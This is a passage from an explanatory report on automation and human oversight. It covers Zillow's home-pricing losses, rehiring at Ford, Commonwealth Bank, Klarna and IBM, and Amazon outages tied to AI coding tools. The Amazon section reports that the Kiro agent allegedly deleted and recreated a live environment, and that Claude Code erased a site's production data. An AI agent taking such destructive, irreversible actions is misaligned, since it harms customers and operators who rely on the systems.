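Barton's figures give some support to the explanation that the market moved in ways the model could not predict. A model that always guessed too high would probably have lost money in the second quarter too. Barton mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. But it is also more comfortable for a chief executive to blame an unpredictable market than a bad decision inside the company.

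### What investors said about Project Ketchup

Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed them to sue as a group. The order contains the fullest court summary of their allegations, but the court did not decide whether they were true.

According to the investors, Zillow Offers originally set prices using both the algorithm and the judgment of specialist pricing analysts. By early 2021 it was buying fewer homes than it wanted and falling behind its competitors. It then launched Project Ketchup, a program to speed up purchases. Purchasing managers allegedly added "overlays" to the algorithm's offers, raising them by as much as 7%. The number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better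 pricing models and strong demand, and allegedly did not mention the overlays.

Project Ketchup also allegedly reduced the work Zillow gave its contractors on each home and the rates it paid them. Many contractors did less for Zillow or turned down new projects, so homes that Zillow could not sell piled up. Each extra month added to the cost of holding them and made it more likely that prices would move away from the forecast. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labor and supplies across the economy. But its chief financial officer also said on the earnings call that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations.

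In *Brief in Opposition*, the investors' filing to the Supreme Court, Melanson, Kathrein and colleagues (2026) say that Zillow publicly acknowledged in May 2021, two months after Project Ketchup began, that its pricing algorithm needed to be more accurate. They also allege that executives privately doubted throughout the year that the company could predict prices. If so, Zillow kept buying homes faster even though its own executives distrusted the model.

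The investors also pointed out that Zillow's stated overpayment, 5% to 7%, was about the size of the overlays, but this match is weaker than it looks. On the earnings call, Zillow gave 5% to 7% as the loss it expected on its homes in the fourth quarter, which depended on costs and the market as well as the purchase price. Also, 7% was the largest overlay, so the average was presumably smaller.

Zillow denies fraud. Its lawyers said that it had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out as the company had hoped", according to *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* (Wolfe, 2026). In that statement, they did not deny that managers raised the offers. The appeals court's 2025 ruling, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, includes Zillow's argument that it did not reveal its use of manual overlays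 until later in November 2021, after the announcements that the investors were suing over. This argument presupposes that Zillow used overlays. Their size, purpose and share of the losses are still in dispute.

The appeals court let the class action continue, and Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court to review the case. The justices denied the petition on October 5, 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement needs a judge's approval, and if it is approved, the allegations won't be tested at trial. The payment is poor evidence of what caused the losses on the homes, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and this lawsuit was about what Zillow told its shareholders.

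### Why an unbiased model overpays

A pricing model can be right on average and still lose money, because the seller decides which offers Zillow gets to act on.

Suppose a home is worth $400,000, the average price of the roughly 7,000 homes Zillow was planning to sell in late 2021. The model is equally likely to offer $380,000, $400,000 or $420,000, so its offers are right on average. But the owner knows what the home is worth and refuses anything less. Zillow therefore buys only when it offers $400,000 or $420,000, and pays $410,000 on average, a problem economists call adverse selection.

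Now suppose that managers add 7% to every offer. The lowest becomes $406,600, so every owner accepts, and Zillow pays an average of $428,000. For 300 such homes, the results are:

| | Model's offers | Offers raised by 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 200 | 300 |
| Average price paid | $410,000 | $428,000 |
| Overpayment per home | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| Total overpayment | $2 million | $8.4 million |

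Zillow buys 50% more homes and overpays more than four times as much in total. Most of the extra overpayment, $5.74 million, goes to the 200 owners who would have sold to Zillow at the original price. Zillow overpays by only $6,600 on each of the 100 additional homes, or $660,000 altogether.

Competition makes the selection worse. If three companies each make an offer with the same pattern of errors and the owner takes the highest, the winning offer averages about $414,600 before anyone adds an overlay. This is called the "winner's curse" because the winning company is often the one that overestimated the home's value the most.

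Real owners are less exacting than the ones in this example. Some don't know what their home is worth, and others will take less for a quick sale, so a home-buying company can make a profit, as Zillow did in the second quarter of 2021. Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. With a share that low, adverse selection could have been substantial, but the figure doesn't show how much there was, because owners also had other reasons to decline.

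Selection can also make tests of a pricing model misleading. If Zillow had compared the example model's offers with the values of all 300 homes, it would have found no bias. To find the $10,000 overpayment, it would have had to limit the check to the 200 homes it bought. A bank has a similar problem when it tests a loan-pricing model on every applicant, because the applicants who accept its loans are disproportionately those it has undercharged.

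### Where people could have helped

If Barton's account is right, people should have doubted the model. Who should have done the doubting depends on the kind of error.

Some errors concern a single home. The model may have no data showing that the basement floods, but a pricing analyst who visits might find out. If analysts halved the errors in the example, so that offers ranged from $390,000 to $410,000, the average overpayment would fall from $10,000 to $5,000. Analysts could wait to check a home until the owner accepts the offer, because the offer costs Zillow nothing before then. If only one serious seller in ten accepts, this would take about a tenth of the work of checking every home. But some owners would lose the price they were promised, and Zillow would get a reputation for it.

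An analyst who inspects a home still can't tell where the market will be in six months. If the forecast for the whole market is too high, the error affects every home, so buying more homes increases the loss. If prices come in 5% below the forecast, the company loses $20,000 on each $400,000 home. The investors say Zillow overpaid for about 18,000 homes. A $20,000 loss on each would total $360 million.

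Human forecasters might have done no better than the model at predicting the market in 2021, so replacing the model's forecast with a person's is not an obvious remedy. The judgment that mattered was how much money to risk on any forecast. Barton, the chief executive, eventually made that judgment. On the earnings call, he rejected the option of blaming freak events, adjusting the model and carrying on, because he thought it would be naive to expect no more such events. This was a sensible use of his authority to stop the system, but Zillow had already bought nearly 10,000 homes in one quarter.

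The second-quarter profit could have been an earlier warning. At 5.76%, it was almost three times the 2% margin of error Zillow had set itself. A model that errs by that much in a company's favor can soon err by as much against it, but people are less likely to investigate an error that makes money, as Michigan's unemployment agency showed.

Zillow was also buying homes faster than the rest of its business could handle them, a problem it could have seen without a price forecast. In the third quarter it bought 6,648 more homes than it sold, and selling that many at the quarter's sales pace would have taken more than six months. Whichever account of the loss is right, a rule that slowed purchases whenever too many homes were waiting for renovation would have limited it, much as a position limit would have limited Knight's.

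### Overruling a model to meet a target

According to the investors, Zillow had analysts who adjusted the algorithm's prices and managers who could overrule it, and the managers made the results worse. This account is harder to reconcile with the view that keeping people involved makes automation safer.

Overrides tend to help when the person has relevant information that the model lacks, such as when an analyst lowers an offer because the roof leaks. A manager who adds 7% to every offer adds no information about any particular home, so all the model's mistakes remain and each offer is 7% higher.

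However, there is a case for the overlays. The investors themselves say Zillow had been losing homes to competitors who offered more. The second-quarter profit also suggests that Zillow had been paying less than it could afford, since it had probably bought most of the homes it sold that spring before or just as Project Ketchup began. Paying 7% more for homes that would have earned 5.76% would have roughly broken even, which was Zillow's goal. On this reading, the overlays were a human forecast that prices would keep rising faster than the model predicted, and people and software made the same kind of mistake a few months apart.

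The reason for an override still matters because it determines when the override ends. Managers who believed the model's prices were too low would have had grounds to remove the overlays once resale prices weakened, but managers who wanted volume would not, because purchases had doubled. According to the complaint, as the court quotes it, Zillow overruled its algorithm "in order to drive volume". A manager with a target of 5,000 homes a month sees the benefit of a higher offer as soon as the owner accepts, but the loss appears only at resale, three to six months later and perhaps in another department's results.

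A company can guard against this without banning overrides. It could require managers to give a reason and an expiry date for each increase, and have someone without a purchasing target approve it. It could also leave a random tenth of its offers at the model's price, risking only the loss of a few purchases. After six months, the resale results would show whether the overlays had corrected the model or just led the company to buy homes at a loss.

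That comparison would also help to separate the two accounts of Zillow's failure. A loss of $569 million on 18,000 homes is about $31,600 per home, close to the $28,000 in the example, but a bad market forecast could produce the same figure without any overlay. Both accounts could also be true. If managers raised offers just before the market turned, the overlays made Zillow pay more for each home, and the turn removed the price growth that might have covered the extra cost.

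When Zillow paused its purchases, its competitors said they were still open for business, according to Melanson and colleagues. This suggests that market conditions alone did not force every home-buying company to stop that October. It doesn't show that the competitors priced homes better, or that human price checks allowed them to continue. They may have had more contractors, bought fewer homes near the peak or tolerated larger losses. It would help to compare each company's profit per home with the share of its offers that analysts changed, including companies that used analysts and still lost money.

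## Companies that automated work and then hired people again: Ford, Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and IBM

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had relied too heavily on automated quality systems and had spent three years adding about 350 experienced engineers. Some news reports simplified this to say that Ford had replaced its engineers with AI and then had to hire them back. Similar stories circulate about Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the payments company Klarna and IBM. All four companies changed course to some degree, but none gave up on automation as Zillow gave up on buying homes.

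### What Ford's software lacked

Ford uses AI to inspect vehicles during assembly. The system runs on iPhones beside the production line and uses software from IBM, Ford's partner since 2020. According to WardsAuto (2026), a workstation identifies the vehicle, the phone photographs a part such as an electrical connector, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies passes or fails the part. If the connector is loose, a worker pushes it in and a supervisor clears the vehicle. The repair takes a second at that point but can take hours once the vehicle is finished.

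Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI would produce a high-quality product if Ford gave it the design requirements. Poon did not name the tools, but his description fits design software better than cameras on an assembly line. Ford's executives seem to have had in mind design mistakes that a camera can't detect, such as choosing a connector that is installed correctly but will corrode in five years.

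Design requirements specify what a part must do but may not record why earlier versions failed. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a vehicle is likely to remember the reasons. TechSpot reports that much of this knowledge was undocumented and never reached the AI's training data when experienced engineers left.

Carscoops (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to a restructuring in 2019, the year before the partnership with IBM began, so AI was probably not the reason people left. Naughton (2019) reported in *Ford to Cut 900 Jobs This Week, 7,000 by August* that Ford was cutting about 7,000 salaried jobs, a tenth of its white-collar workforce, to save roughly $600 million a year. Ford later found that its software could not make up for the lost knowledge.

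### What the 350 specialists do

Not all of the 350 specialists are returning employees. Transport Topics reports that many used to work at Ford and others came from suppliers. Ford later said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent" (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*), so some had never left. In its own press release, Ford mentioned only "roughly 300" veteran engineers (Ford, 2026).

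These engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to catch potential failures before parts reach a factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Carscoops gives the example of Samuel Matt, whose team found during early testing that part of a manual tailgate closure for the Explorer did not work.

This is a much better job for a person than the one Uber gave Rafaela Vasquez. The engineers have days to think about a design, they actively look for faults, and other teams have to attend their meetings. They also bring information that the software lacks, whereas a clerk who approves a machine's output often sees only what the machine has processed.

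Rosenholtz suggests that the engineers are training their own replacements. That may be true for faults they can describe well enough for software to find. But new vehicles have new parts that can fail in new ways, and Ford also has the engineers teaching younger staff, which would make little sense if it expected to stop needing people.

Meanwhile, Ford has expanded its automated inspection and now uses the camera system in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). WardsAuto reports that Ford installed 40 new inspection systems in Michigan in 2026. To launch the 2026 Expedition, Ford's Kentucky truck plant used six times as many AI inspection tools as it had for the previous year's model and also added 203 inspectors.

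### Whether quality improved

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among mainstream brands for initial quality | 10th (2025) | 1st (2026) |
| Problems per 100 new vehicles | 193 (2025) | 152 (2026) |
| US recalls | 153 (all of 2025) | 75 (2026, to September 24) |
| Vehicles recalled | 13.0 million (all of 2025) | 14.0 million (2026, to September 24) |
| Warranty claims paid | $5.83 billion (2024) | $5.73 billion (2025) |

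The ranking comes from JD Power (2026), which surveys buyers after 90 days of ownership and adds data on repairs. Ford reduced its problems per 100 vehicles by 41, a large gain compared with the average for all brands, which fell by 17, from 192 to 175. Ford's lead over second-placed Nissan was only four problems per 100 vehicles.

Ninety days is too short to reveal many of the failures that the veteran engineers are supposed to prevent. The survey also covers annoyances that have little to do with engineering experience. Better cupholders, for example, contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026. Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment (screens, audio and phone connections). Ford attributes this to better software, which it now tests in hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios. So part of the improvement that the press credited to people may have come from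 more automation.

Ford made several other changes in the same period. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality staff under one executive, and it has since replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also involved suppliers earlier in design, which it says helped cut problems at product launches by 30% in a year. Because of these changes, the ranking cannot show how much the 350 specialists contributed. Ford could better estimate their contribution by comparing parts that went through the weekly reviews with similar parts designed just before the reviews began.

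The recall figures in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) are less flattering. Ford set the US record for recalls in a single year in 2025. It has issued fewer in 2026, but by late September they covered more vehicles than in all of 2025. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, calls recalls a "lagging indicator", which is reasonable because a recall in 2026 may concern a vehicle that Ford designed long before the specialists arrived. The lag also means that nobody can fully test Ford's explanation until the new vehicles are several years old. Galhotra would not say when recalls would start to fall.

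Rogelberg writes that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Warranty Week (2025) reports that Ford paid $5.831 billion in warranty claims in 2024, 22% more than in 2023. This implies about $4.8 billion for 2023, so Rogelberg's figure may include all warranty repairs, not only recalls. The one-year increase of about $1.05 billion was larger than the annual saving Ford had expected from the 2019 job cuts. The cuts did not necessarily cause the increase, but a company that lets experienced staff go should count such costs as a possible consequence.

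Ford's warranty claims have since fallen, by 2% in 2025, while those of its closest rival, General Motors, rose 19%, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Expenses* (2026). However, Ford set aside $6.71 billion for future repairs to the vehicles it sold that year, 7% more than in 2024, so its accountants did not yet expect cheaper repairs. By October 2026, Whiston, an outside analyst, was more positive, judging in *Ford Earnings* (2026) that Ford was "doing a good job" on the warranty costs it could control.

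### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was answering calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were among 90 job cuts announced at the time. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff said their workload was growing, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

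The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, took Commonwealth Bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after the bank refused to be open about call volumes. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologized and let the employees keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment.

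According to the union, Commonwealth Bank's management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. That is a mistake in forecasting demand, which the bank could have made without AI. The bank did not say that the bot worked badly, and a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total still rises if customers are calling more for other reasons.

Even on the bank's own figure, the cuts look too large. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours. The bot would replace all of that work only if each of the 2,000 calls took about 51 minutes. If a call took an employee ten minutes, including notes, the bot would save about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine jobs. The bank may have expected the savings to grow or counted other work, but a manager could have done this calculation before announcing the cuts.

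Commonwealth Bank's phone staff noticed the error within weeks. Their union could take the dispute to a tribunal, and management reversed the decision about a month after announcing it. Colleen Taylor, by contrast, could only raise Robodebt's errors with managers.

The reversal was also small. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's contact center staff of about 2,400. The bank has since announced further cuts elsewhere, including those reported in iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. It is also extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

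### Klarna kept most of its automation

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents and would add about $40 million to its profit that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting more human agents so that customers could always reach a person.

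Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes this as rehiring some of the staff that chatbots had replaced. But in November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, about 22% more than in the original announcement. Klarna added people to improve the service for customers who wanted to talk to a person, while the assistant kept handling routine requests.

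The figure of 853 agents is Klarna's own estimate, and the company has an interest in looking efficient to investors. If Klarna based the figure on the number of chats, it may have overstated the labor saved, because an assistant that handles the easiest two-thirds of chats does less than two-thirds of the work.

### IBM's 94%

IBM's assistant, AskHR, answers employees' questions about topics such as leave and benefits. Each part of the popular story about it contains some truth, but the story connects them wrongly. In that story, IBM automated 94% of its personnel work, discovered that it needed people for the other 6%, and tripled its entry-level hiring.

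Fortune (2024) reports that AskHR handles 94% of employee queries. In SHRM (2024), a publication for personnel managers, IBM's head of personnel, Nickle LaMoreaux, describes this more narrowly as 94% of "HR FAQs and policy questions". We can therefore infer little from the figure about cases such as misconduct or poor performance, which IBM leaves to people. It is also not a share of the personnel department's working hours.

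IBM's real reversal came years earlier. In 2018 it told 21,000 managers that personnel staff would no longer answer their questions and that they would have to use the chatbot, according to Fortune (2024). Satisfaction with the department fell sharply. IBM says the score later rose from -35 to +74, and credits immediate automated help with repetitive tasks, faster access to a human expert, and the addition of generative AI. IBM sells AI software, so it has a reason to praise this arrangement.

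In February 2026, IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. The plan covers many departments and, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), includes software developers. Unanswered personnel questions cannot explain why IBM wants more programmers. LaMoreaux said that AI could do most of what entry-level employees did two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten the jobs. Junior developers now spend less time coding and more time with clients, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*.

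IBM's main stated reason is that it will need experienced staff later. If a company hires no beginners because AI does their work, it will have few people with mid-level experience in several years. Ford's experience shows the harm such a gap can do, although its gap came from job cuts, not a hiring freeze.

The 6% is connected to the hiring only in the personnel department. LaMoreaux says in HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* that the department needs more entry-level staff than it did before AskHR, partly to answer complex questions and partly to help employees who had a bad experience with the AI. IBM declined to give hiring figures, The Edge Singapore reported, so it is unknown how much of the company-wide plan this need accounts for, or whether tripling entry-level hiring would add many jobs.

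Information Age also makes the doubtful claim that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 and rehired some of them. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees while IBM hired more programmers and salespeople, according to ArnoldIT's *IBM CEO Replaces Human HR Workers with AskHR AI* (2025). The 8,000 figure may come from Krishna's 2023 forecast that AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years.

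### Why 94% of the questions is not 94% of the work

Suppose a personnel department receives 1,000 questions a week, and software can answer the 940 simple ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Simple questions | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number per week | 940 | 60 |
| Staff time for each | 3 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Total staff time | 47 hours | 45 hours |

The software handles 94% of the questions but only 51% of the work. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the questions would keep six of every 100 people, but the department would still need 49. The software is still worth having because it saves 47 hours a week.

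The remaining staff may also appear to be getting worse at their jobs, because their average time per question rises from about five and a half minutes to 45 once the quick questions are automated. A company that keeps its old targets will then push staff to rush the cases that most need their attention.

Wrong answers to difficult questions can also do more harm, but an average success rate counts every error equally. An employee who gets the wrong date for a public holiday is annoyed, while one who gets the wrong answer about health insurance during cancer treatment could lose thousands of dollars. If the software made 20 errors a week and 19 were about holidays, the one about insurance could still do more harm than the other 19 combined.

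The rate can rise as the service gets worse. If the software answers ten of the difficult questions wrongly instead of passing them on, the rate rises to 95%. A chatbot that never let anyone reach a person would have a rate of 100%. Companies therefore need to measure how many answers were right and what the wrong ones cost, as well as how many questions never reached an employee.

Quality inspection has the same problem in a more extreme form. Ford reports that its cameras inspected 840,000 components in Hangzhou, China, and caught nearly 100 potential defects, or about one in 8,400. A system that passed every component without inspection would have been right 99.99% of the time. Judging the cameras requires knowing how many defects they missed, which Ford could learn only from later inspections, planted defects or customers' repairs.

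This doesn't prove that people handle the remaining cases well. Some are hard for everyone, and others are easy cases that the software fails to handle. The share left to people can also shrink as the software improves, so a staffing plan based on last year's 6% may keep too many people.

### How often companies rehire

Four well-known cases cannot show how common reversals are. The recruitment firm Robert Half surveyed hiring managers in the United States and Canada. Information Age reported in October 2026 that just under one in three of those who had eliminated a role primarily because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. The most common reasons were that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and that the business still needed people's relationship skills and knowledge of the company.

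Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from the message that cutting staff was a mistake. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but the survey question makes reversals look large because it counts managers rather than jobs. If 300 managers each cut ten jobs and 100 of them later refilled one each, a third of the managers would have rehired, but only 100 of the 3,000 jobs, or about 3%, would have come back. A "similar" position may also involve different work, as IBM's rewritten entry-level jobs do.

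The survey's results also depend on which job cuts managers attribute to AI. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation". If a company wanted to reduce costs anyway and gave AI as the reason, its later rehiring may show only that it cut too many jobs.

About two-thirds of the managers in the survey had not rehired. Some presumably found that the software did the work well. Others may have accepted worse service or asked the remaining staff to work harder, and some may still rehire. IBM's cut of several hundred personnel jobs is the best example here of one that seems to have lasted, since the company used the savings to hire in other departments.

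Larger cuts are too recent to judge. The Australian software company WiseTech announced in February 2026 that it would cut around 2,000 jobs. National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500, most of them before Christmas, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). Ford started bringing experienced engineers back in large numbers about four years after its 2019 cuts, so a survey taken a year after a layoff would miss a reversal that slow.

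## AI coding tools and outages at Amazon

A faulty change to Amazon's software can stop everyone from shopping at once, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot at Klarna or IBM reaches one person at a time. In early 2026 the Financial Times linked several Amazon outages to AI tools its engineers use, and Amazon published two rebuttals. The outages were separate incidents, about three months apart in different parts of the company, and Amazon disputes different claims about each.

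### December 2025: a cost-reporting service

In mid-December 2025, a service called Cost Explorer failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies. Cost Explorer shows customers how much they are spending. The failure affected one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China.

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

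In a statement on February 20, 2026, Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that a role, or set of permissions, had the wrong settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon also called the interruption brief and said no customer had asked about it.

These explanations are compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if it has permission to, so the outage may have required both the wrong settings and a bad choice by Kiro. But Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The claim that it did still depends on anonymous sources, as does the 13-hour figure.

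Something similar has happened outside Amazon. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased course data collected over years. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and said that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". His case makes the newspaper's account of Kiro plausible, but it isn't evidence of what happened at Amazon.

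The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about a second outage. The newspaper reported that AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, and Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial concerns where it happened. It is unclear what part an AI tool played in it.

Permissions that cause no harm when an engineer has them can be dangerous when an agent does. An engineer with too much access might never think of deleting a live service to fix a fault, or might at least ask a colleague first. "User error" may be an accurate label for the December outage, but it leaves out this difference. Amazon is still right that the problem to fix was access, because an agent without permission to delete the environment can't delete it, however bad its plan. Amazon has since made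 peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

### March 2026: the shopping site

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest, on March 5, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous code deployment, Tom's Hardware reports.

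The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that staff had prepared for a March 10 meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

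Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. It called the meeting routine and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI.

The two sides may disagree partly because they define AI involvement differently. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon's reply also covers outages from a single week, while the deleted line covered several months, so the reply leaves open whether AI contributed to the earlier incidents. The deletion is hard to interpret because an employee might remove a line for being embarrassing or for being wrong.

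The reports about approval are harder to reconcile. "Controlled friction" could apply to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, which would fit Amazon's denial. But a rule that junior engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes would contradict it. The public record doesn't show whether the report was wrong, Amazon considered such a rule but didn't adopt it, or the denial is misleading.

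### Advice from an outdated page

Amazon concedes one link between AI and the March outages. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one engineer's error to have a wider effect than it should have. But an outage can have more than one cause, and the AI tool's advice contributed to the error that those systems let spread.

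This looks like a commission error, although Amazon has not said whether the engineer could see any evidence against the advice. An engineer who was shown a link to a page last edited in 2021, for example, would have had a reason for doubt and overlooked it. If the tool gave only an answer, the engineer may have had no such reason, and more of the fault would lie with the people who designed the tool and those who left the page up.

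An engineer reading the old page could have made the same mistake, but would have seen its date and author, and perhaps a mention of a system the company retired years ago. An AI tool's answer can omit these details and read like advice based on a current page.

The easiest check would have been to open the page and compare it with the live system's current settings. A second engineer who asked the same tool would probably have received the same advice. To help, that engineer would have had to know that the page was out of date or look at something else. A senior engineer's signature therefore might not have prevented this outage.

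Amazon could also have limited the damage even if no one had noticed the error. Companies often apply a change to a small share of their servers first and reverse it automatically if failures increase. This protects against bad advice from any source, much as a limit on orders would have protected Knight Capital. It also addresses the cause that Amazon named. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its guidance to engineers, but guidance alone may help only partly, as training did with Skitka's students.

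### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

If a company wants senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, the engineers need time to read those changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

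| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

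Human review still increased, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, an increase of about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did fixes made after a change went in. This is evidence against having people review every change, and possibly against human review in general. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or people had not been catching much.

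But the share of reversed changes is a crude measure, because it counts only the errors that someone noticed and chose to undo, and it gives a misspelled button label the same weight as a six-hour outage. Pull requests that fixed bugs also grew faster in number than those that added features, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

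The company is also an unusually favorable case, since it did not limit how much AI its developers could use. AI caused only part of the growth in output. The main estimate is that it raised each developer's output to 1.46 times the earlier level, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The company's target was based on the number of completed changes, so it reflected the extra output but not the less thorough review. In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders warned staff about such measures in a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They called counts of AI use and code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. They also said that these counts have so far tracked useful results well, and that Amazon expects this to continue for some time.

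### More code than finished software

If people cannot keep up with AI, extra code should pile up before it reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found roughly that pattern among more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, by a combined 140% when developers also used agents that write code alongside them, and by a combined 180% with agents that work alone. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the study did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software. It may therefore be fairer to compare 30% with 140%.

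Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the later stages that people still carry out. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write and another ten to review, test and release. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from 20 hours to 11, so the team finishes only about 80% more features despite writing them ten times faster. The researchers also estimate that the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily AI can replace human effort, is 0.25. A value that far below one means extra AI achieves little unless people also do more.

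A bottleneck at review does not prove that reviewers add much, because releases would be held back whether reviewers were stopping bad software or good software was waiting for a signature. Demirer's advice to managers covers both possibilities, since it includes moving staff to the later stages and using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. The paper also reports more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total use, which faster review would not change if people don't want the apps.

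Google DeepMind, which builds leading AI systems, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). This implies that about 12% needed no human involvement. "Steer or contribute" could mean rewording a request or rewriting half the code, so the 88% figure does not measure how often a person prevented a mistake.

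### Checking the work and still missing the fault

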